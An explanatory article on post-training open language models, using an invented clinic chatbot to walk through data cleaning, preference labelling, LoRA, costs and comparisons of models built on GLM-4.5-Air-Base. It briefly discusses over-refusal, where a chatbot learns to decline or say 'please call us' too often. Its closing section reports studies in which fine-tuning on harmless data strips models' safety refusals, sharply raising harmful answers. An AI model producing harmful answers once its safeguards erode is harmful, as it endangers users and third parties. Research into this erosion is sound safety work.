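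The clinic picks the SFT checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model because it wants its own staff's judgements to shape the preference training. If it had less time, it would start from the finished chatbot.

### Preparing the dialogues

The clinic first converts its message logs to the chat format. Each message gets a role (system, user or assistant), and a mask limits the training to the nurses' replies. Amazon's programs also repaired malformed records and dropped any that contained no answer to imitate. They measured each record's length after applying the chat template, because the template's markers and tool descriptions add to it. A clinic's logs have other faults, such as questions with no written reply because a nurse answered by phone, and automatic out-of-office messages, which the chatbot will learn to send if the clinic leaves them in.

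The next step is to remove personal data. A language model can reproduce passages from its training data, and nobody can reliably delete one patient's data from the trained weights. Software finds most names, phone numbers and record numbers, but a rare illness combined with a village and a profession can identify someone without any of them. Replacing each name with an invented one works better than leaving a placeholder, which the chatbot would learn to write in its own replies. Staff then have to read a random sample. If they find no personal data in 300 dialogues, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the dialogues still contain any. Up to 50 of the 5,000 could still contain some, so the clinic should protect the trained model as carefully as the records.

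The clinic also has to keep test questions out of the training data. Amazon's team took about 20 eight-word phrases from each test question and dropped any training example that contained at least half of the phrases from one question. This rule flagged 11,874 examples for overlap with SWE-bench, but inspection showed that these were false alarms, sharing only standard testing code with a single task. Phrase matching also missed reworded questions, so for mathematics and knowledge tests the team searched by meaning as well, checked the closest results by hand, and found 42 more contaminated pairs. Lambert and colleagues used a coarser rule for Tülu 3, removing any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of their tests.

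The clinic sets aside another 400 dialogues for its own test. It should choose them from the most recent months and from patients who do not appear in the training data. A random sample would be less reliable because the same patient may ask the same thing twice and nurses paste standard replies, so some test dialogues could closely match the training data.

### Mixing in released data

If the clinic trained only on its own dialogues, every update would make the model's replies more like the nurses', and nothing would preserve its other skills. The model might get worse at arithmetic, at other languages or at following unusual instructions. Researchers call this forgetting. The usual remedy is to include examples of the old skills, ideally from the model's original training data, which the clinic can use only if the developer released it.

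SFT seems to be the riskiest stage for forgetting. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites studies which found that reinforcement learning changes a base model's internal representations less than SFT does. But reinforcement learning can also do harm, as Amazon found with its unfiltered RLHF prompts.

The clinic's 5,000 dialogues make up 5% of the examples, but their share of the training could be far smaller, because the SFT loss averages over tokens. In Rufus-Air's data, mathematics and coding-agent examples were 18.8% of the records and 49.1% of the tokens that counted towards the loss. The average example had about 3,000 such tokens. Suppose the nurses wrote 300 tokens per dialogue, and the clinic drew its 95,000 examples at random from a mix like Amazon's:

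clinic's share = (5,000 × 300) / (5,000 × 300 + 95,000 × 3,000) = 1.5 million / 286.5 million ≈ 0.5%

At half a percent, the chatbot might hardly pick up the nurses' style. The clinic could repeat its dialogues several times, though the model might then memorise them, or it could choose released conversations with shorter answers. If those also average 300 tokens, the share returns to 5%.

Nobody can say in advance whether 5% is right, but the clinic can test it with a small version of the method Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3. They first built a separate mix for each skill, ignoring the others, to see roughly how good the model could get at that skill. They then combined the mixes, added or removed datasets wherever a skill lagged, and cut down the largest datasets. The clinic can train once on its dialogues alone to see the best result it can expect on its own test, then add released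 data until the general scores recover, and check how far its own test score has dropped.

### Deciding what counts as a better answer

The dialogues contain what the nurses wrote, which isn't always what the clinic would want. For the preference stage, the clinic has the SFT model write two replies to each of 2,000 patient messages and asks staff to compare them. In one message, a patient who missed an evening blood pressure tablet wants to take two the next day. The first reply tells the patient in two sentences not to double the dose and when to call. The second is long and warm, explains how the medicine works, and mentions the double dose only at the end. Patients might prefer the second and nurses the first, while the clinic's lawyer might prefer a third reply that only says to ask a doctor.

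The clinic has to settle this before anyone labels a pair. It could rule that a reply loses if it contradicts the patient's record in its advice or misses a warning sign, however pleasant it is. If both replies pass, the one that answers the question sooner wins. Three people judge each pair, and the clinic drops pairs on which they strongly disagree. The clinic also checks how often "please call us" wins, because if that is the safe choice in most pairs, the chatbot will learn to say it to everyone. Amazon's team faced a similar problem and used fewer conversations in which the right response was to decline, so that the model would not refuse too often.

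Rules like these can also become a checklist for reinforcement learning. In Amazon's instruction-following stage, a model earned a reward only if its answer met every condition. Short programs checked mechanical conditions, such as the number of paragraphs. A language model judged the rest, including whether an answer avoided shellfish dishes for a user who had mentioned an allergy several turns earlier. A clinic could divide the checks the same way, using a program to check that the reply contains the right phone number and a language model to check that it takes the patient's allergies into account.

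A public reward model is the cheapest alternative, but it was trained on other people's preferences. The clinic can test one on a few hundred of its own labelled pairs. If the model's rankings often differ from the staff's, the clinic should train its own or use DPO.

### Dropping tasks that are too easy or impossible

Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Suppose the clinic writes 600 tasks with checkable answers, such as working out the latest time a patient may eat before a 9:30 procedure. The model attempts each task eight times. The clinic drops the tasks that the model solves seven or eight times, following Amazon's usual limit of an 80% success rate.

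Tasks that the model fails on all eight attempts need more care, because a model with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing every time. Amazon's coding stage therefore kept such tasks if a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had solved them at least once. This filter can remove broken tasks, but it also removes sound ones that are too hard for the stronger model.

Filtering removes most tasks. Amazon kept about 2,000 of 10,000 tasks for its general tool-use stage and about 2,200 of 36,614 questions for its search stage. It dropped a quarter of the search questions because the model could answer them from memory, so training on them would have taught it to skip the search. If the clinic kept a similar share, 6% to 20%, its 600 tasks would shrink to between 36 and 120. The clinic would do better to rely on preference pairs, and to reuse the release's own tasks if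 it wants an RLVR stage.

### Training a small part of the model with LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in each weight matrix W. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W frozen and uses

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

where α is a fixed scaling factor and r, the rank, sets the size of the addition. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so LoRA trains 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, the clinic can add the product to W permanently or store the two small matrices as a separate file, called an adapter. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up less than 100 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

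LoRA mainly reduces memory use. At two bytes per number, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to at least 560 gigabytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the requirement as eight or more A100 GPUs, compared with two GPUs and 145 gigabytes for LoRA at rank 16. The clinic's smaller model would fit on one GPU.

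LoRA saves some computing too. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of TRL, says it needs about 67% of the computing of full fine-tuning, but *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA adds operations in both training and use. For large matrices, the arithmetic supports the 67% figure. A training step has three calculations of roughly equal size: producing the output, passing the error back through the model and working out the change to each weight. LoRA skips the third for the frozen matrix, and its small matrices add only about 1% to the other two. When the chatbot is in use, these small matrices do require a little extra computing unless the clinic merges them into W.

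Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends mostly on the amount of data. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The two methods did equally well on small and medium-sized SFT datasets. LoRA fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity, when training used large batches, and when the adapters covered only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward carries only about one bit of information per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million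 parameters to store them in.

Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, ran the closest test to the clinic's case. Its *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes, using between 1,000 and 30,000 examples. LoRA at rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning throughout, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples. The amount of data mattered more than the method, and each doubling of the data brought a similar improvement. After 1,000 examples, every version passed fewer than two of the five checks on average, as judged by a language model. Another 5,000 dialogues would probably help the clinic more than switching to full fine-tuning.

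Other results are less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples when both methods use the same training procedure. The paper also cites an experiment in which raising LoRA's rank to 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's findings about large datasets. A publisher that wants to teach a model a neglected language from billions of words should probably train all the weights, while a clinic that wants a model to reply in a certain way can use LoRA.

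LoRA also tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, it shifts the model's word choices less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* traces the remaining forgetting to a few strong new directions that LoRA adds to the weight matrices. Shrinking these directions after training restored much of what the model had lost, with little harm to performance on the new task.

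The most common mistake is keeping the old learning rate when switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA, which needs a rate about ten times higher. Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer* warns that people often do this. If the clinic did this, it would see little improvement and might wrongly blame its data.

### Testing the new skill and the old ones

The clinic compares the retrained chatbot with the original on its 400 test dialogues. If nurses find 80% of the drafts acceptable, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Judging both chatbots on the same messages narrows this margin somewhat, but a two-point improvement could still be due to chance. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning would be too small for this test to detect.

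General ability needs its own tests. At each stage, Amazon's team chose some tests as targets and others as guardrails, where scores only had to stay within the noise. After the coding-agent stage, for example, the team accepted drops of 0.5 points in instruction following and 0.2 in competition mathematics. The clinic should decide how large a drop it will accept before it sees the results. It also has to repeat its safety tests, since retraining can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it.

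Simulated patients can test whole conversations cheaply, but the scores depend on which model plays the patient. In a customer-service test that Amazon used, switching the model that played the customer changed a score by up to 23.7 points. The clinic therefore has to use the same simulated patient before and after retraining.

### What it costs

Rufus-Air's SFT ran for about 13 days on 64 machines with eight H200 GPUs each, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. At Nebius' on-demand rate of $5.40 per GPU-hour (*AI Cloud pricing*, November 2026), that would cost about $860,000. At AWS's rates of $5.97 to $6.87 for reserved blocks (*Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*), it would cost between $950,000 and $1.1 million. Prices also change quickly. The market rate for the H200 rose 14.7% in a week to $6.88 on 28 November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*,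 2026).

Because the later passes barely improved the test scores, someone repeating the run could probably stop after the first, which takes 105 hours and would cost about $290,000 at Nebius' rate. The saving isn't certain, because Amazon lowered the learning rate gradually over all three passes, and a shorter run would need its own schedule. The reinforcement learning stages cost extra, with each using 8 to 32 machines at roughly $8,300 to $33,000 a day.

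The extra services for training with tools cost little by comparison. The sandboxes that host the task environments add about $10,000 a month. One run through BrowseComp, a web search test with 1,266 questions, costs a few hundred dollars at list prices, including $2 per thousand searches. Amazon trained with a cheaper internal search service, but outsiders could afford the public one. The search stage made about 20,500 attempts with at most 100 tool calls each, so even if every call were a search, the public service would cost about $4,100.

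Suppose the clinic's 100,000 examples average 1,000 tokens and the model is trained on them twice. At Rufus-Air's pace, training would take about 240 GPU-hours. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since the clinic's model is smaller and its examples are shorter. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about seven hours on one GPU running at 40% of its rated speed.

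| | Invented clinic | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 billion parameters | 106 billion, with 12 billion active for each token |
| SFT examples | 100,000 | 9 million |
| Tokens per pass | 100 million | 44.5 billion |
| Passes | 2 | 3 |
| SFT computing | 7 to 240 GPU-hours | About 160,000 GPU-hours |
| SFT cost at $5.40 per GPU-hour | $40 to $1,300 | About $860,000 |
| New human judgements | About $15,000 | None |
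| Sandboxes | None | About $10,000 a month |
| Web search | None | A few hundred dollars per run of one large test |

The clinic's largest expense is its staff. If three people each spend two minutes labeling each of 2,000 pairs, the work takes 200 hours and costs $15,000 at $75 an hour. Failed runs would add to the computing bill, but the clinic could repeat its SFT ten times before that bill approached the cost of the labels.

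Running the chatbot soon costs more than training it. Nebius charges from $1.55 an hour for an L40S, a smaller GPU that can hold the clinic's model. Running it day and night costs about $1,100 a month, compared with about $3,300 for an H100. LoRA can reduce this cost because one server can keep many adapters in memory and use them all at once, so several clinics, or departments with different needs, could share one GPU.

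### When prompting or retrieval is the better choice

Before retraining anything, the clinic should try writing better instructions. A system prompt that describes the clinic's tone and includes a few examples of good replies takes an afternoon to write, and staff can change it the same day if it doesn't work. Even if the prompt falls short, its results are the baseline that a retrained chatbot has to beat.

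Facts belong in documents. With document retrieval, software searches the clinic's files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. If the clinic changes its opening hours or its advice on a medicine, somebody edits one page and the next reply is correct, and nurses can see which page a draft relied on. The clinic can also restrict access to a patient's record to that patient's conversation. A LoRA adapter with tens of millions of numbers can memorise facts too, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* goes too far when it says that LoRA changes only how a model combines existing knowledge. But the clinic couldn't easily find out which facts the adapter had learned, or correct one individually.

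Changing how a model is run can also improve its results more than training does. Rufus-Air's search training raised its BrowseComp score by 3 points. Letting the model keep notes in a scratchpad and clearing old material from its prompt added 10.7 points on the same checkpoint, without any training.

Retraining is the better choice when the model has the right information and still responds badly. The model may write too formally despite instructions, handle the patients' language poorly, or need such a long prompt that every reply becomes slow and expensive. Retraining can also bring a small model up to the level of a larger one on a narrow task. The clinic can find out which problem it has by sorting a hundred bad drafts by cause. If the model lacked a fact in most of them, the clinic needs retrieval, but if it usually had the fact and misused it, retraining may help.

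Many organisations will want both to retrain a model and to have it look up information in documents. In another of Baseten's experiments, researchers trained a model to search a knowledge base of insurance products and answer from what it found. The product details stayed in documents that the company could update.

### Rented training

Training services remove most of the engineering. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers to run the hardware while customers write their own SFT or reinforcement learning loop for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and keep the resulting model. Customers who don't want to write a loop can buy ready-made SFT and DPO jobs. Thinking Machines Lab has a similar service, Tinker, based on LoRA. Such services suit small projects, because renting hardware directly can mean paying for more than they need. AWS, for instance, rents reserved H200s in machines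 of eight, starting at $47.76 an hour.

The customer still has to prepare the data, define a good answer and test the result. The provider also decides which models are available, so a clinic that wants a particular SFT checkpoint from an open pipeline may have to rent ordinary GPUs instead. Using the service also means sending the dialogues to the provider, so the clinic has to finish removing personal data before it uploads anything.

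## What third parties have built and how well it works

Most retrained chatbots start from different base models, so it is hard to tell whether a good score comes from the training or the base model. GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model with 106 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, allows a cleaner comparison because three companies have post-trained it. Z.ai made the official chatbot GLM-4.5-Air, Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3, and Amazon made Rufus-Air.

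### Three chatbots from one base model

Chang and colleagues ran the same 20 tests on all three, and Rufus-Air scored highest on 19. The table shows about half of the results, in percent.

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 |
| Long conversations (Multi-challenge) | 36.0 | 36.5 | 65.8 |
| Hard chat requests (Arena-Hard v2) | 55.0 | 54.6 | 89.1 |
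| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 60.3 | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 26) | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 59.6 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| Customer service, retail (Tau2) | 80.7 | 75.7 | 85.3 |
| Customer service, telecoms (Tau2) | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 22.7 | 12.3 | 37.1 |
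| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 |

Retraining does not guarantee an improvement. INTELLECT-3 beat the official chatbot on 8 of Amazon's 20 tests and trailed it on the other 12. Rufus-Air is weak at creative writing, scoring 38.6 before the final RLHF stage. Amazon did not report that score for any earlier checkpoint. The stages on mathematics, code and tools may have damaged the model's writing, or SFT may never have taught it to write well. The team has not tried a reward model tuned for style.

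Chang and colleagues say that the differences between the three models isolate the effect of the training recipe. The three do share a base model, but Amazon also had newer data to train on. GLM-4.5-Air came out in mid-2025, and several of the public datasets in Rufus-Air's SFT mix date from 2026. Amazon also ran the coding and tool-use tests in the same software it had used to train Rufus-Air, which the other two models had not been trained in.

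The telecoms result needs particular care. Judging by its name, one of the SFT datasets, AReaL-tau2-data, probably imitates conversations like those in the test. Amazon found no copied test questions, but the model may have had far more practice at this format than its rivals. Still, an earlier version of Rufus-Air led both by more than 46 points, whichever of three models played the customer. The retail lead is less secure. It was 10.9 points over INTELLECT-3 when Claude Sonnet 5 played the customer and 0.7 points when Claude Sonnet 4 did.

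Every reinforcement learning stage improved the skill it targeted. The reasoning stage added 5.3 points on GPQA, and the coding stage added 7.3 on competitive programming. The instruction-following stage produced the largest gain, which was in long conversations, and the general tool-use stage added 9.8 points on retail customer service. RLHF added 6.0 points on hard chat requests and improved creative writing. The coding-agent stage, which Amazon stopped when its computing budget ran out, added only 1.4 and 2.2 points on its two tests.

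But these gains do not explain all of Rufus-Air's lead. On BrowseComp, the model already scored 34.2 before the search stage, 11.5 points more than the official chatbot, GLM-4.5-Air. At that point it ran about two searches for every page it opened, while GLM-4.5-Air ran more than six and mostly relied on the snippets. On SWE-bench Verified, Rufus-Air had its whole 15-point lead before the coding-agent stage. Amazon did not track the same set of tests through all eight stages, so it is unclear how much of these leads came from SFT and how much from the stages in between.

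### A medical chatbot

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first fully open pipeline for training medical chatbots. They applied it to five fully open models, including two sizes of the Swiss model Apertus and the SFT checkpoint of Ai2's OLMo 2 32B. As a control, they also trained Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public but whose training data is not.

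The team reused seven public collections of medical questions and added about 340,000 new questions. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the new questions from clinicians' case descriptions, 14,192 clinical guidelines and the existing questions. It also answered all the questions. Where the correct answer was known, the model had eight attempts, and the team dropped questions it never answered correctly. The final dataset contains 534,000 examples.

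Four clinicians rewrote the instructions for generating questions. They narrowed a rule against "outdated" treatments, for example, because it could backfire in places with few resources. One clinician then checked 60 examples from an early version and rejected ten. The team fixed the causes it could identify, but two language models still flagged around a tenth of the examples sampled from the final version. These models are unreliable checkers, since they caught only three of six factual errors.

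The best fully open version, based on Apertus 70B, raised its average on five medical tests from 48.4% to 54.6%. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, scored 63.8%, so the training closed about 40% of the gap. Some of that gain came from longer answers. On HealthBench, where a language model grades open-ended answers against doctors' checklists, Apertus's score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, but only from 35.7% to 40.3% when adjusted for length. If the average includes the adjusted scores, the training closed about 35% of the gap.

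Gemma 3 gained much less from the same data. Its multiple-choice scores barely changed, and after the length adjustment its HealthBench score was lower than before training. Gemma's earlier training may already have covered most of the dataset's content, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the two EuroLLM models, which are also fully open, did not improve on multiple choice either.

The training also made four of the six models much worse at following simple instructions, such as a word limit. Their scores on IFEval, which tests this skill, fell by 17.6 to 31.4 points. The training examples were all medical, so none of them helped preserve the models' general skills. A hospital that needs replies in a fixed format might be better off with the original model. Apertus 70B scored 6.8 points higher on IFEval when Qwen3.8 wrote the training answers instead of GPT-OSS, but slightly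 lower on medical multiple choice.

### Agents for software, finance and medical records

*OpenThoughts-Agent* reports a broader success. The project used SFT to train Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records of another model, GLM-4.7, completing tasks in a computer terminal. The tasks came from four sources, including a public collection of software bugs called SWE-smith and questions posted on Stack Exchange. The closest competitor, Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal, also started from Qwen3-32B but used 264,000 examples.

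| Test | Qwen3-32B | Nemotron-Terminal | OpenThoughts-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 29.1 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| Terminal work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 7.5 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| Calling tools correctly (BFCL) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 85.9 |
| Financial research (FinanceAgent) | 9.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 6.8 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| Average of seven tests | 22.8 | 40.9 | 44.8 |

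The finance score more than quadrupled, although the training tasks were about bugs, Linux and the Tezos blockchain. The team did not use the finance or medical tests while designing the dataset, so it could not have tuned the data to them. Qwen3-32B probably lacked practice at working through long tasks with tools rather than knowledge of finance. A bank that wants an agent may therefore gain more from training on general agent data than on financial documents. Relying on the average score is risky, because Nemotron-Terminal beat OpenThoughts-Agent by almost 15 points on the medical test.

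The project ran more than 100 experiments to choose its data. It compared five models as teachers, training student models on their output. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the tests of the five, but its students did worst. They scored 3.8% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 8.6% for students of GLM-4.7. The choice of tasks mattered even more. Students' scores on Terminal-Bench ranged from 0.4% to 10.9% across 95 ways of producing tasks.

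Small teams can sometimes build useful agents. Dettmers (2026) describes how five researchers at Ai2 built a family of coding agents with 32 GPUs.

Skills learned in one setting can also fail to transfer to a very similar one. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B to repair code in a realistic setup and in a simplified version of it. SFT in the realistic setup brought the model close to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but models trained in either setup failed to generalise to the other. An agent trained on a simplified copy of a company's systems could therefore struggle with the real ones.

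### Smaller languages

Apertus, the starting point for the best of the medical models, shows how a developer can build on open data to serve a small language. *Apertus* (2025) lists 529,000 general SFT examples drawn from the datasets behind Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Its developers added material in many languages, including 46,000 examples in Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers in Switzerland and six main written varieties. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes two new versions that can also handle images and audio. Their weights, code and data preparation are also public.

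Most small languages have no such collection, and machine translation is the obvious substitute. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports consistent gains from translating English training tasks into other languages, and some improvement in English too. Languages that have little data and differ greatly from English benefited most from having their own examples. *Kakugo* (2026) combined translated examples with newly generated ones and improved small models on a range of tasks, though the gains varied by language.

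In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), researchers trained models on 24,000 English examples of tasks such as working out what a user wants. Replacing 2,000 of these with Tamil examples raised scores on the Tamil versions of those tasks by 8 to 10 points. Training on English data alone sometimes lowered Tamil scores. After training on English search tasks, one model's score on the same kind of task in Tamil fell from 93.7% to 67.0%, while its English score changed by no more than 3 points.

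The study also found that a general model handled the switch from English to Tamil better than a specialised one. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 still lost about 12 points after specialised training, whichever data mix the researchers used, while Google's Gemma 4 lost about 4 points without any of this training. Spending an afternoon comparing base models could help a Tamil publisher more than spending months collecting data.

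Specialising a model for translation also has a drawback. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) found that general methods for preventing forgetting did not preserve a model's ability to follow instructions about the translation. A model may therefore keep its scores on general tests but ignore requests that matter to translators, such as one for a formal tone.

### How far fully open models lag

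Rufus-Air and OpenThoughts-Agent both started from models whose pretraining data is secret. Models whose entire training is public are further behind. Feuer estimates that Marin's Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, based mainly on its performing about as well as GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Snowball's average rank among its peers on Marin's tests was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93 (lower is better), but the difference would have to exceed 4.14 to be statistically significant. Ai2 came somewhat closer a year earlier with Olmo 3, whose reasoning version Ettinger and colleagues describe as competitive with Qwen 3 32B, which was then about seven months old.

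Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and reports a gap of 3.4 months for the best open model in mid-2026, down from almost ten around the end of 2024.

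These estimates depend heavily on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. One likely reason is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. If so, the shorter estimates understate how far behind open-weight models are, and Snowball's lag behind those models on public tests may also differ from its lag in practice.

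Snowball's lag and Epoch AI's four months can't be added to estimate how far fully open models are behind the closed frontier, because Marin compared Snowball with models of similar size, whereas Epoch AI looked at the strongest models of any size. Snowball is small, using only about 2 billion of its 67 billion parameters for each token, so it is probably further behind the best closed models than the 13 to 19 months the sum would give.

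Much of the lag seems to come from less computing power. When Marin adjusted the scores for the computing each model used, Snowball ranked first, though not significantly ahead of the second-best model. Feuer calls the method immature. The starting model matters too. After identical medical training, Gemma 3 27B scored 58.7% on average and Apertus 70B scored 54.6%, although Apertus has more than twice as many parameters.

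Open post-training can keep up much better when it starts from another developer's strong base model. In Amazon's tests, Rufus-Air beat Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, an open-weight model of similar size from 2026, on 12 of 20 tests, tied on one and lost on seven, usually by two points or less. Published scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, also of similar size, are well above Rufus-Air's in web search (63.8 to 37.1) and science (86.6 to 75.6). The test setups differed, but the gaps are too large to dismiss.

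### What outsiders have contributed

Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena, the non-profit where Feuer works. Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, made the version that works better in a terminal, using an SFT method called Plateau Dropping. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre made the one that corrects its mistakes. Donghyun Lee, also at Berkeley, worked on the reinforcement learning software and trained a version that specialises in coding.

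OpenThoughts-Agent has 50 authors from more than 25 universities, companies and research centres, and they used public supercomputers in Germany, Italy and the United States. Nezhurina was one of its lead authors and Feuer was one of its two senior authors, so some of the people who improve these pipelines also build them.

Most people who reuse a release never join the project that produced it. Amazon took 3,109 programming problems for Rufus-Air from Dolci, the data Ai2 published with Olmo 3. The examples from Tülu 3 were used to train Apertus, and through it they influenced a medical chatbot that Tülu's developers had no part in.

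### What the scores leave out

Nearly all of these results come from benchmarks, and a good score does not establish that a chatbot helps anyone at work. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite research in which models that excelled at medical exam questions did significantly worse when the same cases came up in conversation with a patient. They state that their own models are not meant for clinical use, and that they have no evidence about how the models would affect doctors' work or patients' health. In Amazon's customer-service tests, language models played the customers, so the tests did not measure whether real customers would hang up or cancel their contracts.

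A clinic also can't tell from an average score of 54.6% how often the chatbot would make a rare but dangerous mistake, such as recommending a harmful dose, or whether a nurse would notice. Even experts struggle to judge safety. When clinicians compared pairs of answers for Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' benchmark, their agreement on which was safer was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinic would learn more from a trial in which nurses check every draft and record what they had to change, how long it took and which errors could have hurt someone.

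## How retraining weakens safety unintentionally

Retraining a chatbot for one job can make it more willing to help with harmful requests, even when all the new training data is harmless. The retrainer may not notice. For example, a clinic that checks its chatbot's answers about antibiotics has no obvious reason to test whether it will write a phishing email.

The finding goes back to experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. They then trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary data for a single pass, using Meta's recommended settings for the Llama model. Of the datasets used, Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers,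 and LLaVA-Instruct consists of questions about images. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful.

| Training data | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The starting figures for the same model differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, but extra passes through the data did not necessarily weaken it further. The models lost more of their resistance to harmful requests in some categories than others, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning among the weakest.

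### How much the training method matters

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger effect with much less data. They trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, or 25 updates. The share of harmful answers to Qi and colleagues' requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. More safety training beforehand did not prevent this. After being trained to imitate refusals from a set of about 10,000 examples, the Llama model gave no harmful answers, but the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%.

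These runs were harsh enough to lower the original Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. After a run with 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. A retrainer would probably notice that such a model was broken. The Qwen result is more worrying, because that model lost most of its refusals but less than five points on MMLU.

After LoRA training on 100 examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of the requests and the Qwen model to 4.5%, slightly less than before the training. Training on 5,000 examples raised the rates to 44.8% and 9.1%, so a clinic with 100,000 examples can't rely on LoRA to keep its chatbot safe.

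Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples with LoRA. The model's average harmfulness on a five-point scale was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after. Harmfulness also changed little in two other models trained on 1,000 such examples. Safety did fall when they trained models to answer harmless requests they would previously have refused. A clinic that wants its chatbot to stop refusing innocent questions about overdoses should therefore take particular care to test it on harmful questions about them.

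### Why harmless data has this effect

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began each answer for it with "I apologize, but I cannot". Nearly every example answer in an ordinary dataset starts helping immediately, so a model that learns to begin this way may skip the refusal and answer a harmful request.

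The researchers tested the idea by holding the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's choices. Their code multiplies each token's effect on the weights by

weight = 2 × σ(β × log(p_original / p_new))

where σ is the same function as in the reward-model loss. Suppose a token has become twice as likely as it was in the original model. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2 and the weight is 0.4, so further training has less than half its normal effect. For tokens after the fifth, β is 0.1 and the weight is 0.97.

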